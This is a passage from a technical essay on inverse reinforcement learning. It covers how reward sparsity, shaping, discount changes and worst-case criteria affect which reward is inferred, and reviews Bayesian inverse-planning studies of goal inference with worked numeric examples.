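The goal reward has a lower L0 count than the step cost on any map where some steps don't enter the station. It has a lower L1 norm only on larger maps, because the step cost adds 1 to the norm for each transition, while the goal reward adds 9 for each entrance. The four-square corridor has six transitions and one entrance, so the step cost has the smaller norm there, 6 against 9. The 10 by 10 grid with a terminal corner has 457 transitions and two entrances, so the goal reward has the smaller norm, 18 against 457.

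Now suppose the operator stops discounting by setting γ to 1. Under the step cost, a 10-step route totals −10 and a 30-step route totals −30, so the robot still takes the shorter route. Under the goal reward, only the discount favored shorter routes, so both routes now total 9. Reaching the goal is still better than never reaching it, but the robot may take any number of steps to get there.

A smaller change, such as raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, can also make the two rewards lead to different behavior. Suppose the robot can pay a toll of 3 at the start to take a 10-step route instead of a 20-step one. At γ = 0.9, the shortcut is worth 2.27 under either reward, so the robot doesn't pay. At γ = 0.99, the shortcut is worth 8.65 under the step cost but only 0.79 under the goal reward, so only a robot with the designer's reward, the step cost, would pay.

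This sensitivity is general. If one state has a potential of X, shaping adds γX to the reward for stepping into it and subtracts X from the reward for the next step out. An agent with a different discount γ′ values these two terms together at (γ − γ′)X instead of zero. If γ is 0.9, γ′ is 0.91 and X is 1,000, shaping lowers the agent's return by 10 for passing through that state. A large enough X can reverse any preference. Skalse proves that once the discount changes, two rewards that differ only by shaping can disagree as much as any two rewards can, on a scale from 0 (identical policy rankings) to 1 (opposite rankings).

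The observer can also be wrong about the demonstrator's discount. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, for all the standard behavioral models, even the slightest error in the discount rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. Estimates of how people discount the future vary considerably, so an observer of human behavior will nearly always have the discount somewhat wrong.

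Sparsity offers some protection here, because a reward with a potential of 1,000 in some state has a very large L1 norm. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid their negative results, provided the true reward remains among the candidates. A preference for the fewest nonzero entries would fail that condition in this example, because it would discard the step cost, which is the true reward.

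### Paying for the turn instead of the goal

In the second example, an agent stands at a fork. Turning right leads to a dead end, which ends the episode with no reward. Turning left leads into a one-way corridor of five squares, and the agent then needs five more moves to reach a terminal goal. The designer's reward is 1 for entering the goal.

Turning left is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If the potentials of the five corridor squares equal their values (0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1) and all other potentials are zero, then the move from the first corridor square to the second gets 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0. The next three moves also get 0, and entering the goal gets 1 − 1 = 0. Only the left turn now has a nonzero reward, 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.59.

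Over the transitions that can occur, each version has one nonzero entry, so the L0 count ties them. The L1 norm is 1 for the goal reward and 0.59 for the payment at the turn, so the norm prefers the payment. The logarithmic cost agrees, at 0.46 against 0.69. (A fine of 0.59 for turning right is equally cheap under both costs, which is the ambiguity between seeking A and avoiding B again.)

The reward is smaller because moving it one step earlier multiplies it by 0.9. Where the agent has nothing to decide, the norm falls with every step back toward the last decision. If there were another square before the fork, moving the reward back to it would not reduce the norm, because the right turn would then need a penalty of 0.59 to remain the worse choice.

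Suppose we add a second fork, so that the agent may start at either one, and both left turns lead into the same corridor. Rewarding each left turn now takes a total of 1.18, which is more than the goal reward. But a reward of 0.66 on the first move inside the shared corridor is smaller than both. For the goal reward to be the smallest of all, the two routes have to stay separate until the last square before the goal.

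| Where the reward is | One fork | Two forks, whole corridor shared | Two forks, only the last square shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each left turn | 0.59 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| On the first move after each turn | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| At the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sparsity thus tends to favor rewarding the goal when many separate decisions serve it, and rewarding the decisions themselves when few do. In an open grid, nearly every square offers a decision and many routes meet only at the end, so sparsity tends to favor rewarding the goal. A train traveler makes one decision on the platform and then sits for hours, so the reward function with the smallest L1 norm gives a reward for boarding and nothing for arriving.

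The number of decisions needed before the goal reward has the lower sparsity penalty depends on the distance to the goal and the discount factor. If the goal is 20 moves beyond each turn and the discount factor is 0.9, rewarding one turn adds only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 to the penalty, compared with 1 for rewarding the goal. The goal reward therefore has the lower penalty only if there are at least nine forks with separate routes.

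These two rewards can also lead to different behavior when the discount factor changes. Suppose someone adds a reward of 0.8 at the dead end and raises the discount factor to γ = 0.99. Under the designer's reward, the goal is now worth 0.95 from the fork, so the agent should still turn left. The reward for the turn is still 0.59, so an agent trained on it goes right.

### Counting transitions and changing the map

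The 0.59 for turning left is only part of the shaped reward, which assigns a number to every pair of squares, including moves that the walls currently prevent. For example, a jump from the third corridor square to the dead end would get −0.81. A program that saves the reward as a list of observed transitions omits the numbers for blocked moves and may well treat the missing entries as zero.

Suppose the corridor collapses beyond its second square, and a new door connects the former dead end to the goal. The dead end no longer ends the episode, and the agent can reach the goal by turning right and walking through the door, a route worth 0.9 under the designer's reward.

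With the complete shaped reward, the agent correctly turns right. If it turns left, it still receives 0.59, but it then gets stuck on the second corridor square, where every further step gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 = −0.073. Discounted back to the fork, these negative rewards total −0.59 and exactly cancel the initial 0.59. Walking through the new door gets the full reward of 1.

Under the saved list, turning left is worth 0.59 and everything else is worth zero, so the agent walks into the collapsed corridor and stays there. A list made from the goal reward would also omit the new door, because its only entry is the last step of the old route. But both turns would be worth zero, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the wrong one.

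*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) identifies the same problem in rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Such a reward has to include the potential of the square the action originally led to. If the action later leads somewhere else, that potential is wrong, and the reward no longer belongs to the original equivalence class. Shaping is therefore guaranteed to be safe under any dynamics only if the reward depends on the actual next state.

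Which reward counts as sparsest also depends on which transitions the L1 norm covers. The agent can leave six squares and could conceivably enter eight, which makes 48 pairs. Over all of them, a reward of 1 for entering the goal from anywhere has a norm of 6 and the complete shaped reward has a norm of about 17.5, so the goal reward is now sparser, even with a single fork. If the norm covers only the transitions the demonstrator made, the fine for turning right has a norm of zero and is the sparsest, as the fines in the four-square corridor would be.

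Counting every conceivable move would therefore bring back the goal in this example. But with a learned reward model, we would have to rely on the model's output for moves no one has seen, where its errors are likely to be largest.

### When the designer wants a dense reward

Designers often have a good reason not to write a sparse reward. A learner that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal has to reach that goal by chance before it can learn anything. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call a reward *informative* if it speeds up learning, and they note that this typically requires dense rewards. They also want rewards to be sparse so that people can interpret them. Their method, EXPRD, lets a designer trade off informativeness and sparseness.

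In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) explains how EXPRD measures a reward's informativeness for a learner that adds up rewards over only the next few steps. For each state, the measure calculates how much better the right action is than each wrong action, both over those few steps and in the long run. The score falls whenever the short-term gap is smaller than the long-term gap, and the best possible score is zero. The experiments combined the scores for learners that look 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps ahead.

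Shaping with the optimal values as the potential produced the fines in the four-square corridor. It gets a perfect score at every horizon, but it usually makes rewards nonzero almost everywhere.

EXPRD instead limits how many states besides the goal may have a reward. It selects these states one at a time, adding the one that allows the largest improvement in informativeness, and optimizes the rewards on the selected states. Every policy that is optimal under the new reward must also be optimal under the original one. To check this, the designer must already know how to solve the task, so the method is for teaching a learner, not for discovering a solution.

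The main test used a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms, with a goal in the top right corner and a 10% chance that a different action would replace the chosen one. The learner used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The table gives the average number of training episodes, over 40 runs, that the learner needed to earn a given share of the full expected reward, always measured by the original reward.

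| Reward used for training | States with a nonzero reward | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal reward | 1 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| Shaped with the optimal values | 49 | 5 | 15 |
| Hand-crafted | 6 | Never | Never |
| EXPRD on the hand-picked states | 6 | 773 | 14,252 |
| EXPRD, goal and 3 other states | 4 | 474 | 1,514 |
| EXPRD, goal and 5 other states | 6 | 280 | 822 |
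| EXPRD, no limit on states | 49 | 48 | 90 |

Adding rewards on five states cut the time to reach 95% by a factor of 25, and the shaped reward was more than fifty times faster than that. The sparsest reward in the table describes the task perfectly, but it was by far the slowest of those that worked, so a designer who cares about training time would have little reason to choose it.

The hand-crafted reward shows that a few plausible-looking rewards can be worse than none. It gave 1 for the right action and −1 for any other in five states, including the doorways between rooms. A learner can probably exploit this by repeatedly stepping through a doorway and back into it. With the experiment's discount of 0.95 and no random moves, earning 1 every second step forever is worth about 10.3, more than the 10 available at the goal. EXPRD fixed the problem on the same states by changing the reward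 values. It did much better when it could also choose the states, and it selected the doorways even though nothing in its input marked them as important.

In a second task, the learner moved along a line and had to pick up a key before going to the goal. It could not learn the task from the original reward, but it did learn with EXPRD. The rewards EXPRD added included a large bonus for picking up the key.

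An observer who has only the trained agent's behavior and prefers sparse rewards might well recover "reach the goal with the key" and drop this bonus. That would be the task the designer started from, but not the reward the designer used. Dropping the bonus is an improvement if the observer wants to know what the agent is for, but it removes the information that matters most for predicting how a half-trained agent will behave.

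EXPRD preserves the original task only in that any policy that is optimal under the designed reward is also optimal under the original. The two rewards may rank suboptimal policies differently, so the designed reward need not be a potential-shaped version of the original, and searching over potentials may not recover one from the other.

A later paper, *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024), describes a teacher that revises the reward during training based on what would most improve the learner's current policy. The finished policy results from a series of rewards, so there is no single written reward to recover.

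### Choosing a reward by its intended use

The simplest reward can fail when the discount or the map changes, so one alternative is to start from how someone will use the reward. Skalse and colleagues ask whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer for a given use. Any of them will work if so, but when the answers differ, this test doesn't measure how bad a wrong choice would be.

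Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the damage. They define an application as a set of possible outputs, such as policies, together with a loss that says how bad each output would be if a given reward were the true one. For planning in a new environment, the loss is the difference between the best achievable total reward and the total that the chosen policy earns. Their rule is to choose the output x that solves

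minimize over x: the largest loss(r, x) over all rewards r that fit the data.

The size of this loss also shows whether the data are good enough for the purpose. If even the best choice could turn out very badly, the user needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

A one-step example shows the difference from an all-or-nothing test. One candidate reward gives 1, 0 and 0 for three actions, and the other gives 0.9, 1 and 0. The candidates disagree about the best action, so the test fails. But the first action loses nothing under one reward and only 0.1 under the other, so it is a safe choice. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest mixing the first two actions equally, but this would lose 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the first action about 91% of the time.)

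Their own small experiment simulated a person, Alice, who valued three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how strongly she preferred one driving policy to another, and the true answer was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fit gave answers between −0.62 and 1.02. The algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary reward that fit could lead to an error of 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback had not established which policy Alice preferred, and a method that returned only the sparsest reward would not have shown this.

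A rule that picks the reward with the smallest worst-case loss may choose one that doesn't fit the demonstrations at all. Suppose one candidate reward gives three actions 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. Following either candidate risks losing 1, while a reward that makes the third action best loses 0.5 in either case. The rule would therefore choose that reward, even though neither candidate makes the third action best. A sparsity preference, by contrast, chooses only among rewards that explain the demonstrator's behavior. If the environment doesn't change, a reward for copying the demonstrator's whole policy can also satisfy the worst-case rule.

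In the charging-station example, the worst-case rule does better than sparsity if the only candidate rewards are the step cost and the goal reward. With γ set to 1, the shortest route is optimal under both, while wandering could lose a great deal under the step cost. The worst-case rule therefore makes the robot take the shortest route, which sparsity doesn't require.

But the full equivalence class has many more members. Setting Φ to −20 outside the station turns the step cost into a reward of 1 for each step before the last and 19 for the last. This reward is equivalent to the designer's at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 1 it rewards the robot for staying out forever. Once the candidates include it, hurrying may also lose an unlimited amount, so the worst-case rule no longer favors hurrying.

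Something has to exclude such rewards, and sparsity is one possibility. But on the 10 by 10 grid, the reward for staying out has an L1 norm of 493, compared with 457 for the step cost and 18 for the goal reward. A limit on the norm could keep the step cost and exclude the reward for staying out only if it happened to fall between 457 and 493.

The rule's choice also depends on the scale of the rewards. At the fork with the collapsed corridor, suppose the demonstrator wanted either to reach the goal or to turn left for its own sake. Turning left could lose 0.9 and turning right could lose 0.59, so the rule favors turning right if it has to commit to one direction. If the left turn is worth 1 to the demonstrator, the rule favors turning left. Both rewards for the turn explain the original behavior equally well. Lazzati and Metelli limit rewards to between 0 and 1, which keeps the possible losses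 finite but makes the rule's choice depend on that range.

They recommend collecting more feedback where possible, and otherwise making stronger assumptions to narrow the set of candidates. Stronger assumptions lower the worst-case loss that the algorithm reports, but they add the risk of excluding the true reward, which the algorithm can't measure. At the fork, keeping only the candidates with the smallest L1 norm excludes the designer's goal reward, so the reported loss doesn't cover the case in which that reward is the true one.

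## Assuming that the agent is heading for a goal

At the fork, the L1 norm ranked a reward for turning left above the designer's reward for reaching the goal. An observer can avoid this by considering only rewards for reaching a place. The observer lists the places the agent might be heading for, assumes the agent wants to reach one of them and cares about little else, and calculates which one best explains its movements. Cognitive scientists call this *Bayesian inverse planning* because it runs a model of planning in reverse.

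### One update with two goals

The observer needs a list of candidate goals, a prior probability for each, and a planner that gives the probability of every action under each goal. The planner is usually *noisily rational*, meaning that it makes mistakes but makes larger ones less often. In the standard formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent takes that action and then follows the shortest route. With β = 0 the agent moves at random, and with a large β it nearly always takes the best action.

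Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor of seven squares, with goal A at the left end and goal B at the right end. Each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal, and β = 1. The agent steps right. If its goal is B, going right leads to a total reward of −3 and going left to a total reward of −5, so the probability of going right is e⁻³/(e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.88. If its goal is A, the probability is 0.12. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives B a probability of 0.88.

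Each step to the right multiplies the odds in favor of B by e², or about 7.4. After two steps, the odds are about 55 to 1, and B has a probability of 0.98. An observer who initially thought A ten times as likely as B would give B a probability of 0.42 after one step and 0.85 after two.

### What the list leaves out

Each goal on the list stands for one reward function. The list for this corridor contains "reach B, with a penalty of 1 per step", but it has none of that reward's shaped versions, such as a set of penalties for moving left, and no reward for pressing "right". The observer has given the missing rewards a prior probability of zero, which no data can raise.

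Fixing the step cost at 1 rules out rescaled versions in the same way. The formula multiplies the cost by β, so an agent with β = 2 and a step cost of 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and a step cost of 2. With the step cost fixed, β accounts for any difference in scale.

Like a ban on negative rewards, the list determines how the observer interprets the agent's choice between rooms A and B. If the list contains "reach A" and "reach B" but not "avoid B", the observer will conclude that an agent that enters A wants to be there, even if it was fleeing B.

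### How people judge where an agent is going

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether this kind of calculation predicts human judgments. Participants watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze. In the first two experiments, the maze had three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The models gave the agent a penalty of 1 for each straight step or for standing still, and √2 for each diagonal step.

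They compared four models of the agent's goals. In the simplest, the agent has one fixed goal. In the second, the goal can change after any step with some probability, and in the third, the agent can have a subgoal on the way to its final goal. The fourth is a simple heuristic that uses only the agent's latest move.

In the first experiment, 16 people rated how likely each goal was when the animation paused. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged which goal the agent was heading for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an agent reach its goal from one or more starting points and predicted its route from a new one. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human judgment, corrected for overfitting.

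| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model did worst in every experiment. In one maze, the shortest way to B led through the gap, but the agent walked around the wall, so people rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be the goal. When the agent then turned toward B, people switched to B, but the fixed-goal model still favored A because of all the agent's earlier moves. Under this model, a detour can only be a mistake, so it fit people's judgments best with a β of 0.5, compared with 2 for the model with changing goals.

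In the second experiment, the fixed-goal model had to give the same answer for every point on a path. In the third, it always predicted the most direct route, even after the agent had repeatedly detoured through the same square.

Adding subgoals creates a risk of overfitting, since a long enough list of subgoals can explain any path. Bayesian inference limits this risk by dividing the prior among the possible subgoals. Suppose an agent in an open grid of 17 by 8 squares is as likely to have one subgoal as none, and any of the 136 squares could be the subgoal. A subgoal at a particular square then starts out 136 times less likely than no subgoal. If a detour through that square is 20 times as likely with the subgoal as without it, one detour leaves the odds at about 7 to 1 against the subgoal. Two detours through the same square from different starting points make the odds about 3 to 1 in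 favor, and three make them about 59 to 1. People followed the same pattern, becoming more confident in a subgoal when detours were longer or the agent repeatedly visited the same place.

The correlations measure agreement with other observers, so they do not show that people or models find an agent's true goal. The participants also knew that the dot was pursuing a goal, and in the first two experiments they knew what the candidates were. No single goal prior matched people best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose a type of goal that suits the behavior they see. This is supported by the fact that the model that best matched people in each experiment also gave the highest probability to the paths in that experiment.

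### Comparing the cost of two plans

Calculating an action's probability in every state is expensive in large problems. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, need only two plans for each goal. One is the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other is the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the probability of the observations under that goal is

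1/(1 + exp(βΔ)).

Suppose an agent can move up, down, left or right at a cost of 1, and its first move is up. Goal M is three squares directly above the start, and goals L and R are two squares to the left and right of M. For M, the shortest plan that starts with up takes 3 moves and the shortest that doesn't takes 5, so Δ = −2. With β = 1, the probability of the first move given M is 0.88. For L and R, both plans take 5 moves, so the probability is 0.5. If the goals were equally likely at first, M now has a probability of 0.47 and L and R have 0.27 each, even though going up first is optimal for all three.

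The method ignores how many plans are equally short. Six of the ten shortest routes to L begin by going up, so 0.6 would be a better estimate than 0.5. Ramírez and Geffner accept this approximation because it lets them use existing planning software unmodified.

They tested the method on six kinds of problem, including stacking lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With an optimal planner and at least half of the agent's actions, the true goal was always among the goals ranked most likely. With a tenth of the actions, this was still true in every block problem, but on average six words tied for first. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found cut the time per block problem from about 20 minutes to under one minute, but it was less accurate. It never ranked the true word first with a tenth of the actions, and did so 73% of the time with all of them. The list of possible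 goals included the true goal in every problem, so the experiment did not test what happens when the true goal is missing.

### Priors over the reward in every state

A prior over a list of goals is very restrictive. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of noisy agent but let each state have its own reward. They suggest several priors for different kinds of problem.

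Ramachandran and Amir recommend a uniform prior between −R_max and R_max for an observer with no prior knowledge. If most states have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior. The Laplace density is proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ), so its logarithm falls in proportion to |r|, and finding the most probable reward means maximizing the fit minus an L1 penalty. They state that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns this most probable reward when the policy is optimal and the observer sees all of it.

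Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average of the posterior distribution to its peak, since the posterior may have several peaks. Averaging usually removes sparsity, because a Laplace prior gives no probability to a reward of exactly zero, and the average of many nonzero rewards is rarely zero. When an agent chooses room A over room B, the uniform, Gaussian and Laplace priors all give an average reward that is positive at A and equally negative at B, so the average does not show whether the agent is seeking A or avoiding B. The average is still useful for acting in the same environment, where they prove that the best policy for the average reward has the lowest expected loss.

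For planning problems, where a few goal states should have high rewards and the rest low ones, they propose a beta distribution with the density

1/√((r/R_max)(1 − r/R_max)), up to a constant.

This density is highest near 0 and near R_max. Because it is symmetric, high rewards are as likely as low ones. On a grid of 100 squares, about 20 would have a reward in the top tenth of the range. An asymmetric beta distribution with a mean of R_max/100 would come closer to a single goal. Both distributions exclude negative rewards, so they also rule out "avoid B".

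The last prior, borrowed from the Ising model of magnetism, links the rewards of neighboring states. Ramachandran and Amir used it for adventure games in which an agent looks for treasure. Whether a door is locked hardly matters once the agent has the treasure, so states that differ only in the door should have similar rewards. They recovered the true rewards significantly better with the Ising prior than with uniform and Gaussian priors.

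They also compared their method, with a uniform prior, to Ng and Russell's on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Their method came much closer to the true reward. But the true rewards were Gaussian random numbers, so nearly every state had a nonzero reward, and the demonstrators were imperfect. Both conditions put Ng and Russell's sparse method at a disadvantage.

### Splitting a demonstration among several goals

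Several simple rewards can together explain complicated behavior. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How assign each observed action to a subgoal whose reward is a positive constant in one state and zero everywhere else. The method infers the number of subgoals and their locations.

The prior that controls the number of subgoals is called a *Chinese restaurant process*, after an imagined restaurant whose customers tend to join crowded tables. An action joins an existing subgoal with probability proportional to the number of actions already there, and starts a new subgoal with probability proportional to a constant η. Suppose η = 1 and the first nine actions are split six to three between two subgoals. The tenth joins the larger group with probability 0.6, joins the smaller with probability 0.3 and starts a new one with probability 0.1. The order of the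 actions doesn't matter, unlike in the methods that look for rare switches over time.

In a 20-by-20 grid, the method located all three subgoals of a simulated demonstrator. In another test, the demonstrator visited four subgoals in a loop and returned to its start. The method again located all of them, whereas three algorithms that assume a single reward never settled on a reward that explained the behavior.

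A third test used a demonstrator with no subgoals, whose reward was a random weighted sum of its distances from six places. Michini and How found that their method predicted the demonstrated actions as well as the algorithms designed for such rewards. So a set of subgoals can fit the actions of a demonstrator that has none, and an observer who took the fit as evidence for the subgoals would be wrong about what the demonstrator wanted.

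To save computation, the method considers only states that the demonstrator visited. It therefore cannot infer a goal that the demonstrator tried but failed to reach.

### Agents that fail and backtrack

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent whose errors come from limited planning. For example, an agent that wants a blue gem behind two locked doors may use its only key on the first door without realizing that it will need another for the second. It can no longer reach the gem, but its choice of door is still good evidence that it wanted the gem.

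The model agent searches for a plan until it uses up a random budget, then follows the most promising partial plan. It plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer's algorithm, *sequential inverse plan search* (SIPS), keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After each observation, it extends the plans that have run out, gives more weight to guesses that match what the agent did, and drops unlikely ones.

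Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL, which needs the value of every action under every goal. The ordinary version of Bayesian IRL estimated these values by sampling states at random, which failed in the larger problems. An "oracle" version sampled the states on the observed paths, so it needed the whole path in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of the path.

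| Problem | Goals | SIPS, 1/4 | Oracle, 1/4 | SIPS, 3/4 | Oracle, 3/4 | Ordinary Bayesian IRL, 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53% | 42% | 67% | 86% | 92% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 44% | 74% | 80% | 33% |
| Block words | 5 | 78% | 73% | 91% | 96% | 56% |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 65% | 94% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

SIPS was more accurate than the oracle early in three of the four problems, but the oracle was more accurate later in all of them. The ordinary version did no better than chance on the gem problem and on intrusion detection, because its value estimates had not converged. Its results are therefore weak evidence about whether noisy actions or limited planning is the better model of the agent. SIPS was also much faster than the ordinary version, taking 0.86 seconds per step in the gem problem compared with 154.

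SIPS had an advantage in these tests, since the researchers generated the imperfect paths with the same planning model and settings that it assumed. On paths from five people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem problem and 73% with block words, three quarters of the way through each path. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument concerns a harder problem, in which the observer does not know how the agent plans.

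SIPS, which models agents with limited planning, interpreted backtracking more like people did than the oracle did. In one path, an agent picked up a key on the way to the yellow gem, then went back for another key that it needed for the blue gem. People and SIPS then judged the blue gem to be the more likely goal. The oracle still favored yellow because it assumes that agents make random mistakes, and such an agent is quite likely to undo them. Across ten paths, SIPS's judgments correlated at 0.89 with the average judgments of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the oracle's.

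### Nearby goals and long lists

An observer might reasonably expect agents to head for nearby goals. Suppose a goal's prior probability halves with each extra step of distance, and an agent is walking toward two candidate goals in the same direction, one 3 steps away and the other 10. The nearer goal starts out 2⁷ = 128 times as likely. Steps toward both goals barely change these odds, but if the agent walks past the nearer one, the observer can rule it out immediately. The prior would therefore mostly affect early predictions.

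A preference for nearby goals can also come from the planner. At the fork in the earlier example, five one-way corridor squares lead to the designer's goal. Suppose every square is a candidate goal with a reward of 1, γ = 0.9, and the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If the agent's goal is the first corridor square, turning left is worth 1 and has probability 0.73. If its goal is at the far end, turning left is worth 0.59 and has probability 0.64. After ten left turns, the first corridor square is about 3.6 times as likely as the designer's goal, even with equal priors. The agent has to walk the whole corridor either way, so the rest of its path can't correct this. Removing the corridor squares from the candidates would recover the designer's goal.

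Long lists also take time to search. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which people guess what word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. The available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words, depending on the round, and the prior favored common ones. Their algorithm proposes a few words that complete the letters already stacked, then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the actions. If someone has stacked "ink", the algorithm might propose "pink". If that person then puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because the "t" would have to come off again.

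One hundred people played these games. The researchers measured how much each model's distribution of guesses overlapped with the players' guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined algorithm scored 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for checking every word and 0.30 to 0.32 for completing words without inverse planning. These differences are small, but the combined algorithm was about as accurate as checking every word and needed far less computation. It matched people most closely when it kept only two guesses at a time.

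A short list of guesses may omit the true goal. Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1, so the observer can become very confident in a wrong one. In the seven-square corridor, two steps to the right gave B a probability of 0.98. If the agent was walking to an unlisted coffee machine two squares from the start, the observer would be almost certain of the wrong goal. The observer can propose new guesses after each action, which gives it another chance to include the right one.

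Language models can help to set up such problems. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, used one to translate a story about a game show into a formal planning problem. A Bayesian planner then inferred which of three trophies the contestant wanted. Its inferences matched people's judgments better than a language model's direct answers did. The stories named the three trophies, so the language model did not have to propose the goals. If it did, the planner could not infer any goal that the language model left out.

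### When the destination is not all that matters

A demonstrator may also care about the route. Suppose A is four squares east of the start and B is four squares north, but mud lies on the direct route to A. A demonstrator heading for A steps north, walks east past the mud and steps south again. An observer who considers only destinations, with equal priors, β = 1 and a reward of −1 per step, gives B a probability of 0.88 after the first step, 0.62 after the second and 0.18 after the third.

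The observer infers the right destination but the wrong reward. A robot given the reward "reach A, with a penalty of 1 per step" will walk straight through the mud. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because no reward on the list depends on mud. If the observer also estimates β from the data, the estimate will fall, and the observer will mistake a careful demonstrator for a careless one.

A subgoal model could explain the detour better, but for the wrong reason. It might place a subgoal on a dry square beside the mud. A robot using this model would still make the detour if the mud dried up, and would walk into the mud if it spread to that square.

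*Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy et al., 2020) addresses this problem by giving each stage of a task both a goal and a set of constraints, which may apply only during part of the demonstration. For example, a robot might have to keep a tool aligned with an object while moving it. In simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the method generalized to new environments better than earlier IRL methods, but it can infer only the kinds of constraints included in its model.

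Actions that prevent side effects can affect the inference even less. Suppose the demonstrator stops to close a gate so the dog can't get out. If closing the gate brings the demonstrator no closer to A or B, it is about equally unlikely under both goals, so the observer's probabilities for the two goals hardly change. The inferred reward gives the robot no reason to close the gate.

The cost of time is also an assumption. Someone with a step cost of 1 and β = 2 moves around a map just like someone with a step cost of 2 and β = 1. Suppose both can pay a toll of 15 to save ten steps. The time saved is worth 10 to the first person and 20 to the second, so only the second should pay. An observer who fixes the step cost at 1 will conclude that neither should, and a robot acting for the second person on that assumption will take the long way around.

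## Preferring goals that are short to describe

A fixed list of destinations leaves out goals such as "go to A and then to C" or "recharge, but dry off first if you get wet". An observer could add such goals one at a time, but a *grammar*, a set of rules for combining a few basic words into longer expressions, can generate all of them. If each rule has a probability, the grammar also defines a prior over goals, in which longer goals are less probable.

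### From a grammar to a prior

Suppose there are three places, A, B and C. With probability 1/2, a goal is a single place, and each place is equally likely. Otherwise, it is two smaller goals joined by "and", "or" or "then", each equally likely, and the same rules generate the smaller goals. Each symbol, whether a place or a connective, therefore multiplies the prior by 1/6. "A" has a prior of 1/6, "A then C" has three symbols and a prior of 1/216, and "(A or B) then C" has five symbols and a prior of 1/7,776.

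Now suppose A and B are cafés, C is an office, and A is much closer than B. Someone stops at A every morning and then goes to the office. "A then C" predicts this, and so does "(A or B) then C", because a person who would accept either café goes to the closer one. The prior makes the shorter goal 36 times as likely, and watching more mornings doesn't change that ratio. If the person would have been happy with either café, the prior has picked the wrong goal, and a robot with that goal has no reason to try B when A closes.

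Observations can distinguish between goals of the same length. "A and C" has three symbols, like "A then C", but it allows the visits in either order. On a map where both orders are equally short, a person with the goal "A and C" would start with A only half the time. Each day the person visits A and then C therefore doubles the odds of "A then C" relative to "A and C".

### What people infer from a path

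In *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017) used a grammar with these three connectives and a prior that penalizes length. For each desire, their model computes every sequence of places that would satisfy it. The agent is assumed to usually pick a sequence that takes little effort and then follow it efficiently.

They showed 33 people 19 drawings of an agent's path among three places, eight covering one day and eleven covering two. For each drawing, participants rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they believed the agent had each of three desires. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the ratings. A simpler model, with the same prior but no assumption about efficiency, only checked whether the path satisfied the desire, and its correlation was 0.80. When the agent went to A and then C, participants favored "A then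 C" over "A and C", as the full model did. The simpler model could not distinguish the two desires, because their descriptions are equally long.

Both models penalize length, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.80 measures the benefit of modeling efficient action. The experiment had no model without the length penalty. Participants also rated only the three desires to which the full model assigned the highest probability, so they could not favor one that it ranked lower. Like Baker and colleagues' study, this one measured only agreement with human observers.

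### Rules learned from a few demonstrations

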